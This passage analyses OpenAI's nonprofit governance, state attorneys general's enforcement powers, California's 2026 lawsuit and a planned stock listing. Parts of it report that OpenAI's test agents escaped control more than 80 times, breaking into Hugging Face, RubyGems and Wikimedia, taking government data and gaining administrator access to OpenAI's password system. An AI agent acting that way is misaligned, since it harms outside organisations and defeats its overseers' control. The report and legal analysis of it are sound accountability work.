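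Congress may get some of these records first. Republican Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records of how it handled rogue AI activity, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Hawley said it was reckless to keep testing after OpenAI had detected problems.

For anyone who obtains the records, the best place to start is the decisions to resume testing on July 7, restart training on August 28 and release Astra. Management wanted to proceed each time, so these were the committee's best opportunities to disagree. An email from Kolter telling managers to wait another week, with a reply agreeing to it, would be better evidence of the committee's practical power than all of the announced pauses.

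## Who can enforce the conditions, and have they been kept?

Emails like that usually become public only when someone can demand them. Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware can, and both have subpoenaed OpenAI since the break-in at Hugging Face. Their power to investigate comes from state law and predates the recapitalization. The October 2025 agreements added meetings, advance notice of some changes and, in California, a court to hear disputes.

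### What California can demand

Bonta and the Foundation are the only parties to the California agreement. A lawyer from OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary signed it on the Foundation's behalf. Many of the promises concern what the company will do, so if the company broke one, Bonta would probably ask a judge to order the Foundation to make the company comply.

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company managers every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also give the office "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". Bonta can therefore ask about safety without opening an investigation. But members of the Safety and Security Committee, who should know most about the subject, don't have to attend unless they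 also belong to the other committee.

The Foundation must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

1. A change of control of the company.
2. A change to the mission in the company's charter.
3. A charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of the Class N stock in some other way.
4. A move of either headquarters out of California.

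Once the 21-day notice period ends, the Foundation can consent to the change even if Bonta opposes it, and he would have to persuade a judge to stop it. The notice gives him time to go to court before the change becomes hard to undo. It must contain all the material facts, and an incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, so OpenAI can't start the 21 days with a vague letter.

Bonta can hire outside experts to review these changes and charge the Foundation for reasonable costs. This would matter in a merger, where OpenAI would have its own bankers and corporate lawyers. But the right covers only changes that require 21 days' notice, so the memorandum wouldn't make the Foundation pay for an expert to examine OpenAI's testing environments.

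The list also leaves out most of the dangerous things a chief executive might do. For example, it didn't require OpenAI to warn Bonta before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

### What would happen after a breach?

San Francisco's Superior Court hears disputes under the memorandum. The agreement ends only if OpenAI and California both consent in writing, so OpenAI can't withdraw on its own.

The memorandum sets no fines and no deadline for fixing a breach. Bonta would have to ask the court to order OpenAI to do what it promised, and a judge could punish OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed the order. This would work well for a specific promise, such as letting Zico Kolter attend the company's board meetings, but a judge couldn't easily tell which measures to order to enforce the vague promise about teenagers.

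Bonta could also make a more drastic argument if OpenAI misled him. He agreed not to object to the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material, so he could argue that he was free to object. But investors have since bought shares in the new company, and a court would be very reluctant to unwind their purchases. The argument is probably more useful as a threat in negotiations than in court.

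Critics have asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to reopen the agreement. In a letter that the Economic Security Project publicized in May 2026, they called on him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to assess whether the Foundation's governance and its record under the memorandum protected those assets from conflicts of interest. He isn't known to have done either.

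### Delaware's terms and the states' older powers

Delaware's terms are more specific than its public announcement suggested. Not For Private Gain identifies paragraphs in the Delaware statement that match California's rules on meetings, training, and 21 days' notice for the first three kinds of change. Only California gets notice of a headquarters move.

California has a signed agreement, whereas Delaware has a statement by Jennings that rests on OpenAI's commitments. If OpenAI broke a commitment, Jennings would probably rely on her existing powers over Delaware charities. She could sue the charity's directors in the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, for neglecting the mission or wasting charitable assets. In an extreme case, Delaware law lets the attorney general ask that court to revoke the charter of a corporation that has abused its powers.

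California's charity-supervision law gives Bonta similar authority to protect the Foundation's assets and enforce its purpose. The memorandum makes some cases easier to win. If the company failed to publish a yearly report, for example, he would only have to show that it missed the deadline. To show that directors breached their fiduciary duties, he would usually have to prove disloyalty or serious carelessness, and a San Francisco judge would have to apply Delaware law.

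Both attorneys general are elected, so enforcement depends partly on who wins the next election. Baker (September 2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a new political group linked to the AI industry had paid for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary for Jennings's office. OpenAI's promises would still bind it under a new attorney general, but that person could decide not to spend money enforcing them.

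### Who else can sue?

The Foundation could sue the company for breaching the contracts between them, including the one that gives the committee its approval right. As a large shareholder, it could also sue over breaches of the charter. But the directors who sit on both boards might have to approve a lawsuit about their own decisions. Kolter or Paul Christiano would probably do better to take evidence of a breach to one of the attorneys general.

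Other shareholders need a minimum stake to sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit, the interests of people affected by the company and the public benefit. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires the plaintiffs to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

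At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% of the company is worth about $17 billion. Apart from the Foundation, only Microsoft and a few other investors could hold that much, and they mostly invested to make money. In a listed company of the same value, a $2 million stake, about 0.0002% of the shares, would be enough.

Section 367 may not cover the mission-only rule, because that rule forbids directors from balancing competing interests on safety and security. A shareholder with a much smaller stake might therefore be able to sue on the company's behalf if the rule is broken. The shareholder would still have to meet the usual requirements for such lawsuits, including first asking the board to act or showing why that would be pointless. No court appears to have decided whether such a lawsuit could proceed.

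People who own no shares can't use either route. Under Delaware's PBC law, directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. The memorandum also doesn't give the public a right to enforce its terms.

Outside groups can still sue under laws that protect consumers or computer owners. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the Foundation and the company as defendants, alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, which had opposed the recapitalization, and their lawyers include Tyler Whitmer, who also signed Not For Private Gain's September update.

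Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult for a campaign group that wasn't hacked itself. But in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a medical association count staff time spent responding to an insurer's policy as such a loss, so the nonprofits have a chance. If they won, a judge could order OpenAI to test its models more safely. The order would enforce consumer law without deciding whether the Foundation had neglected its mission.

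### How did Elon Musk's lawsuit end?

Musk, a donor to the nonprofit, came closest to getting a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He argued that its leaders had turned it into a business for their own benefit.

Musk asked California Attorney General Bonta to join his lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta's office refused because it didn't see how the lawsuit served the public interest, Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (April 2025). When Musk asked again, a supervising deputy attorney general replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that her office was answering only as a courtesy, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

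On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. OpenAI won, but neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether it had wronged the charity, so the verdict is not an approval of the recapitalization or of Sam Altman's conduct. An appeals court would have to reject the finding on timing before any court could decide those questions.

The verdict doesn't bind Bonta or Jennings, since neither was a party. California also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, so Bonta may still have time to sue, even though Musk sued too late. He could use evidence from the trial, including Kolter's testimony about the committee and the list of Altman's investments.

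### California's lawsuit of November 2026

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of an inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco's Superior Court, along with 100 unnamed "Does", whom plaintiffs in California commonly include so that they can add defendants later.

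The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two laws. Under one, the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. He says it promised secure testing environments and constant oversight but deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, failed to follow its own policies, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

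He also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, which means an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. He argues that other people shouldn't have to pay to protect their computers from OpenAI's experiments. The nuisance claim looks harder to win, because nuisance cases traditionally involve things like pollution or blocked roads, and OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company didn't injure the public at large. But California's courts have applied nuisance law broadly, including against companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes.

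#### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the cases in the complaint, including attacks or intrusions at RubyGems, which distributes software code, and at the Wikimedia Foundation. Agents also took data from Australian government websites and gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems.

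The total doesn't show how serious the typical case was. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said most of the cases the company had identified were of low severity and had little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). That may be true, but the few cases known in detail are serious enough to support a lawsuit.

#### Did OpenAI obstruct the investigation?

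Bonta says OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to detail all the incidents it knows of. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive.

Large companies often hand over documents in stages, and Bonta sued less than seven weeks after the September subpoena, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was hiding something or working slowly. But if Bonta is right, OpenAI's behavior is hard to reconcile with its promise in the memorandum to provide timely information. Company managers were supposed to be available to his office every quarter, yet he still felt he needed subpoenas and then a lawsuit.

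#### What does California want?

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and remove the danger they create. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from conduct he considers risky and to pay $2,500 for each violation (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, OpenAI would owe $2.5 billion. The court order could matter more than either sum, because Altman and his managers would have to obey it whatever the Foundation's directors thought.

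Bonta is responsible for protecting the Foundation's charitable assets, but his suit against it could reduce them. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of those assets, and a penalty on the company would lower the value of the Foundation's shares. But because the Foundation is a defendant, he can demand its records as evidence, which could include minutes showing what the committee knew about the testing and when.

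OpenAI's main public answer, according to Boone, is that Bonta seems to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported similar attacks by their own models. It is weaker as a legal defense, because a company usually can't excuse a misleading statement by pointing out that its competitors had the same problem. Pusateri also cited OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

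#### Does the lawsuit enforce the memorandum?

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint against OpenAI apparently doesn't seek to enforce the conditions. Its title page cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. Its introduction doesn't mention the memorandum, the mission-only rule or the Safety and Security Committee, and it treats the Foundation and the company as a single business called "OpenAI". Bonta could have sued a company that no nonprofit controls on the same grounds.

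He probably had practical reasons for this choice. The Unfair Competition Law carries financial penalties, which the memorandum lacks. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, he would need evidence of what directors considered in making a decision, and in the July incident they may not have made one. It is much easier to compare what OpenAI told the public about its testing with what happened.

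The memorandum doesn't stop Bonta from suing on other grounds. It states that its terms don't determine either side's rights in other litigation, and he reserved all of his rights when he signed it. If the company's documents show that directors put revenue ahead of safety, he could later add a claim under the memorandum or charity law.

### What has Delaware done?

Delaware's Department of Justice has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). The state has not sued over the break-in. The report appeared on November 2, about a year after Jennings approved the recapitalization.

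The subpoena shows that Jennings wanted more information than her regular meetings with OpenAI provided, but it doesn't mean she has concluded that OpenAI broke its commitments. A Delaware investigation might also be better suited to questions about the directors, because Delaware law governs their duties and Delaware judges have more experience with those duties than any other judges in the country.

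### Have the conditions been kept?

In September 2026, the Not For Private Gain coalition checked 20 of the commitments against public information. It rated five as kept, presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, and rated one as partly kept and one as uncertain. It rated three as potentially broken and none as definitely broken. The remaining two, the second Foundation-only director and the yearly report, weren't due yet.

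The table covers duties that have a deadline or a clear trigger.

| Duty | When | Public evidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board | By October 28, 2026 | Christiano joined on September 9 | Yes, unless "current" director excludes newcomers |
| A public report on the company's progress toward the mission | At least yearly, so first due around October 28, 2026 | None by early September | Unconfirmed |
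| 21 days' notice to California | Before the Foundation consents to any of the four changes | No such change known by early September | No known breach |
| Foundation directors available for meetings | Twice a year | Neither side has disclosed any dates | Unknown |
| Company managers available for meetings | Quarterly | Neither side has disclosed any dates | Unknown |
| Training for people on both boards | Yearly | OpenAI hasn't disclosed any | Unknown |
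| A copy of the committee's approval contract for California | Promptly | The contract isn't public | Unknown |

Bonta's office would know the answers to most of these open questions. It could publish the dates of its meetings and confirm that it has the contract without revealing anything confidential. The memorandum requires OpenAI's people only to be available to meet, so OpenAI wouldn't have broken it if the office had never asked for a meeting.

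#### Does the Foundation have to staff the committee?

The memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, whatever people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, but it doesn't require the Foundation to ask for them. The *OpenAI Report Card* incorrectly claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to "properly staff and resource" the Safety and Security Committee.

Not For Private Gain describes this duty correctly but rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with it because the committee seems to have no staff of its own. That would be a breach only if the Foundation had requested staff and the company had refused.

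The Foundation's directors might still be at fault. They owe the charity a duty of care, and after the break-in it would be hard to argue that five part-time members could oversee OpenAI's safety without any help. Jennings or Bonta could argue under charity law that the directors breached that duty.

#### Teenagers and charitable assets

OpenAI has taken several steps to protect minors, but Not For Private Gain rates the company only "partially compliant" because of lawsuits and experts' doubts. Boone reports that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has caused to children and adults. The states could win all of these cases without proving that OpenAI broke the memorandum's loosely worded promise.

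The coalition presumes that the Foundation's assets are still in California, but it is concerned about OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI hasn't said whether its contribution would come from new shares or from existing ones, such as the Foundation's. If the whole 5% came from the Foundation's original 26%, the charity would lose almost a fifth of its stake, and other investors would lose nothing. The Foundation could apparently make this gift without 21 days' notice, because ordinary shares don't affect control of the board. Bonta would then have to rely on his older power to protect charitable assets.

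#### The first yearly report

The company must publish "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate progress toward the mission. The first is most naturally due by late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization, although OpenAI might argue that any date in 2026 would meet the requirement.

The memorandum doesn't specify what the report should cover. Not For Private Gain suggested eight topics, including how OpenAI defines safety and security decisions, what the committee has done and which directors count as independent. It also wants to know how OpenAI would carry out the Charter's promise to stop competing in some circumstances. If OpenAI left all of this out and published only promotional material about medical research and new users, Bonta would struggle to show that it had broken the agreement.

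## Would a stock-market listing weaken the Foundation's control?

A stock-market listing would require OpenAI to publish far more than a promotional report. It wouldn't take away any of the Foundation's legal powers, but it would probably make them more expensive to use. If the committee halted a model, the share price could fall within minutes, and the Foundation would lose money as one of the largest shareholders.

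### Where the listing stands

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a draft registration statement, which includes the prospectus describing the offering to investors. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It hadn't decided when to go public and said some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

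In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). The next month, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and mentioned the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that market conditions were not the reason.

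By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. It wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected. EconoTimes also reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November, no higher than two months earlier. OpenAI now has a commercial reason to wait, in addition to the safety reason Altman gave, which may have been sincere.

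OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a prospectus yet. A company can keep its draft private while the SEC's staff review it, but normally has to publish it at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Until then, the charter OpenAI filed in October 2025 is the best guide to what rights public shareholders would have.

### What a listing leaves alone

The Foundation's Class N share would still carry a majority of the votes for directors, however much stock the public bought. The mission-only rule would also survive, and new shareholders would have to accept the protection from liability that comes with it. Fried and Reiter quote the charter as saying that no director or officer has "any liability whatsoever" for complying with the rule or helping others comply. If directors halted a dangerous model and the stock fell by a fifth, shareholders couldn't hold them liable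 for the loss.

Stock exchanges normally require most of a company's directors to be independent, but they exempt companies in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors. OpenAI would probably qualify for the exemption because of the Class N share. Its promise of an independent majority would then depend on the states' conditions alone.

The bigger danger is that OpenAI tries to change the terms before it lists. If the structure discouraged investors, OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to relax the October 2025 conditions. Jennings and Bonta have little reason to agree while they are investigating OpenAI and Bonta is suing it. But the Foundation's directors might be tempted to give up its vetoes. If bankers estimated that investors would pay 5% more for OpenAI without them, that would add more than $60 billion at the target valuation, and part of it would go to the Foundation.

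### Quarterly forecasts and shares that employees can sell

Analysts who follow a listed company publish quarterly forecasts of its revenue, and the stock usually falls if the company misses them. If OpenAI told analysts to expect a new model in June and the committee halted it in May, shareholders would lose money. The directors must ignore those losses, but they would know before voting that the losses were coming and that the financial press would report them. OpenAI could ease this pressure by refusing to forecast revenue or announce release dates.

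Market pressure might also affect decisions that never reach the committee. In a paper whose abstract LexBlog published, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". One of Goldblatt's examples is prolonged commercial pressure that doesn't set off any formal check. Suppose managers cut safety testing from six weeks to four so that a model comes out before the quarter ends. The committee could object, but the managers wouldn't have to ask for its approval if the tests still met OpenAI's written standards.

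Employees' reactions are harder to predict. In November 2023 they depended on OpenAI to arrange a sale of their shares, and the board's decision to dismiss Altman put that sale at risk. After a listing, they could sell on any trading day once an initial ban on insiders' sales ended, usually after about six months. Employees who had sold most of their shares would have less to lose if the board dismissed Altman again, but the others could see from the share price how much the decision was costing them. The worst time for the Foundation to act would probably be during the ban, when employees could see what their shares were worth but couldn't sell.

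A listing could also relieve some of the pressure from investors. As a private company, OpenAI depends on a few very large investors who can bargain over its structure, as SoftBank did when $22.5 billion of its investment depended on the recapitalization. Public shareholders mostly have to accept the terms in the prospectus or invest elsewhere. They would still influence OpenAI through the share price, because OpenAI will probably need to raise more money after it lists.

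### Would disclosure help?

In July 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose every governance risk, along with what each could cost investors. Aguilar and Bracy wrote that the agency should pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI did so. They were worried because the SEC had proposed rules that would require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations. They also revealed that Bonta's office, in response to their public-records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. A prospectus has to describe important legal proceedings, so the public might learn more about that investigation from it.

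The coalition presented this as a way to protect investors, but it could help the Foundation's committee and the attorneys general at least as much. Under the SEC's standard rules, companies must disclose dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. A contract to buy electricity from Helion, in which Altman has a $1.7 billion stake, would almost certainly count.

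Listed companies also generally have to publish contracts with their major shareholders unless the contracts are unimportant. The unpublished contract that gives the committee its approval right is between the company and the Foundation, so a listing might make it public. OpenAI could redact some details, but it would struggle to justify hiding whether it must wait for the committee before releasing a model.

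A listing would give directors a personal reason to check what OpenAI says about safety. They can be liable for false statements in a prospectus unless they investigated reasonably, and no company charter can waive that federal liability. If the prospectus stated that the committee reviews every frontier model before release, a careful director would ask Kolter whether it was true.

Disclosing in the prospectus that the Foundation might give up profits for safety could even make it easier for the Foundation to do so later, because investors could hardly claim that OpenAI had misled them.

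These disclosure rules have limits. Lawyers tend to write warnings so broadly that they reveal little, and a warning that the Foundation "may" act against shareholders' interests wouldn't show whether it ever has. The SEC checks whether a company has told investors enough, not whether its safety committee is effective. Shareholders who sue over misleading statements recover only their own losses, so a hospital hacked by an AI agent would get nothing from their lawsuit.

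In *Coming Soon*, the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) expects a listing to further weaken companies' incentives to put the mission above profit, but also to give outsiders new ways to hold them to their promises through shareholder activism and securities law. That seems right, although the pressure for profit would start on the first day of trading and securities lawsuits would take years.

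### The Foundation's own money

The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock. If halting a release lowered the share price by 10%, that stock would lose about $14 billion in value, more than 340 times what the Foundation gave away that year. The Foundation's rights to further shares would lose value too.

Releasing a dangerous model could also hurt the share price, so the Foundation's financial interest doesn't always favor speed. But the Foundation loses money only from harm that falls on OpenAI. Suppose the release has a 5% chance of causing an accident that would halve the share price. The Foundation's expected loss on its stock is 2.5%, or $3.5 billion, compared with a loss of $14 billion from halting the release. Going ahead would leave the Foundation richer on average, even if the accident would do a trillion dollars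 of damage to other people.

The mission-only rule should exclude this calculation, but a director could call the $14 billion a loss to the mission, because the Foundation's money pays for medical research and defenses against AI's risks.

Fried and Reiter add that the Foundation's directors have a more personal reason to care about the share price. The directors decide which causes get the Foundation's money, so a lower price reduces their influence. Fried and Reiter think this matters only "on the margin", and the directors don't own the Foundation's shares themselves, so the motive is surely weaker than executives' interest in their own wealth.

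Fried and Reiter also doubt that today's directors will endanger investors in the short run. Competitors would take up any profitable work OpenAI gave up, and its engineers might leave and continue a halted project elsewhere. They expect the directors to be tempted to let profit or growth override the mission, and suspect that the attorneys general may lack "the will, the means or the political clout" to stop them. Since they wrote that in May, Bonta has shown he is willing to sue OpenAI, though not yet over its directors' duties.

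#### What would selling shares change?

A listing would let the Foundation reduce this conflict by selling stock at a public price. If it had sold half of its shares and put the money into government bonds, a 10% fall in the share price would cost it $7 billion instead of $14 billion, and it would still choose every director. It will probably have to sell some shares anyway, because it has promised $25 billion in grants and OpenAI, whose losses are widening, is unlikely to pay dividends.

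Selling shares would be awkward for the Foundation because members of its committee often know about problems with unreleased models before investors do, and trading on that kind of information is illegal. For example, the Foundation couldn't safely sell in the week before the committee halted a release. It would need to schedule its sales months in advance and keep to the schedule whatever the committee learned.

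The Foundation would also give up future gains by selling shares. If AGI makes OpenAI extremely valuable, these shares are the charity's main way to secure part of that wealth for the public. A gradual, scheduled sale of perhaps half the stake looks like a reasonable compromise, though the Foundation would still hold its warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises a great deal.

### Novo Nordisk and Hershey

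Aguilar and Bracy wrote that OpenAI would be the first company controlled by a tax-exempt charity to go public. Hershey is at least a close precedent, since a charitable trust already controlled it when it listed in 1927. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, also has public shareholders and a controlling foundation.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Does the controlling body need the company's profits? | Can investors remove that body? |
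|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation chooses all of them | For its grants, yes; its mission may require giving up profit | No |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation chooses most of them | Yes, to pay for research and grants | No |
| Hershey | A trust chooses all of them | Yes, to run a school | No |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses most of them | No | Yes, with a large enough majority, as of May 2026 |

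#### Novo Nordisk's board in 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns only about 28% of Novo Nordisk but has about three-quarters of the votes. By 2025 the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen sharply. The foundation wanted to replace more of the board than the company's chair, Helge Lund, would accept. On October 21, Lund and six other directors announced that they would step down. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates on November 14, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became the company's chair too.

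This is good evidence that a charity with a minority of the shares can take over a listed company's board, here in less than four weeks, so a listing doesn't have to make such control useless. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation was trying to make the company more successful, which its investors also wanted. Fried and Reiter point out that most of the foundation's goals depend on steady income from Novo Nordisk. OpenAI's Foundation would most need its control when it wanted the company to earn less, and investors would then oppose it.

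The Danish foundation could also judge its company's board from outside, because most of the foundation's directors did not sit on that board. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors sit on OpenAI's company board, so to replace its members they would have to remove themselves or close colleagues. The Danish foundation moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement, in which Taylor chairs both boards, when it made its chair the company's chair.

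#### Hershey's sale in 2002

In July 2002 the trust that funds the Milton Hershey School, a boarding school for poor children, said it was considering selling its controlling stake in Hershey. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey stock. The share price rose by about a quarter on the news, but people in Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared that a buyer would close the local factories. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to block the sale and won a temporary order in September. The trustees then turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley.

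The case suggests that Bonta or Jennings could act quickly if OpenAI's Foundation tried to give up its Class N share. They would ask a judge to keep things as they were until a full hearing, which is much easier to get than an order making directors use their control properly.

The Hershey case also suggests, less encouragingly, that an attorney general may put other interests ahead of a charity's. Fisher was defending jobs in the town, while the school's pupils might have been better off with the money from the sale. A 2008 study of the case by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, which Fried and Reiter cite, concluded that stopping the sale destroyed a great deal of value for the trust and the other shareholders. A California attorney general might likewise care more about keeping OpenAI's jobs in the state than about its mission.

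OpenAI's Foundation does have a choice that the trustees lacked, because it can sell all its ordinary shares and keep control.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic filed publicly for a listing in October 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and its founders hold, through a company, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Fortune reported that month that the trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The trust would therefore lose no endowment if its directors delayed a profitable model, and in this respect it is better placed than OpenAI's Foundation.

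The trust is easier to remove, though, because as of May 2026 a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could abolish it. Fried and Reiter think this "kill switch" makes the trustees less likely to harm investors but also less able to pursue their mission. If the founders' 50.1% counts toward that majority, public shareholders couldn't abolish the trust alone, and its survival would depend partly on the executives it is supposed to oversee.

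### Do all such structures yield to the market?

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, published a comparison of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make similar promises to benefit humanity but have very different legal structures. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) concludes that all three follow the market in the end, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

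The argument depends partly on how much money AI companies need. OpenAI is the strongest example, since it has changed its structure twice to attract investors. Lévesque also cites Anthropic's prospectus, which reports an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But that loss is less than 4% of revenue, so Anthropic may soon depend on investors much less. And although needing money puts a company under pressure, showing that the pressure determined what it did would require cases in which the mission and profit clearly conflicted and the company chose profit.

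Three companies are also too few to show that structure makes no difference. They differ in their leaders, products and finances as well as their charters, and they compete with one another. If a careful company lowered its standards because a rival had done so, its structure might still have delayed the change.

"Any tensions" is probably too strong. Goldblatt's paper describes how Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026, at a risk to its whole business. OpenAI, which had more elaborate protections for its mission, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form". This is one episode, and OpenAI may have objected privately. But if Goldblatt is right, a company's behavior under pressure depends mostly on its chief executive, the person OpenAI's structure is supposed to be able to overrule.
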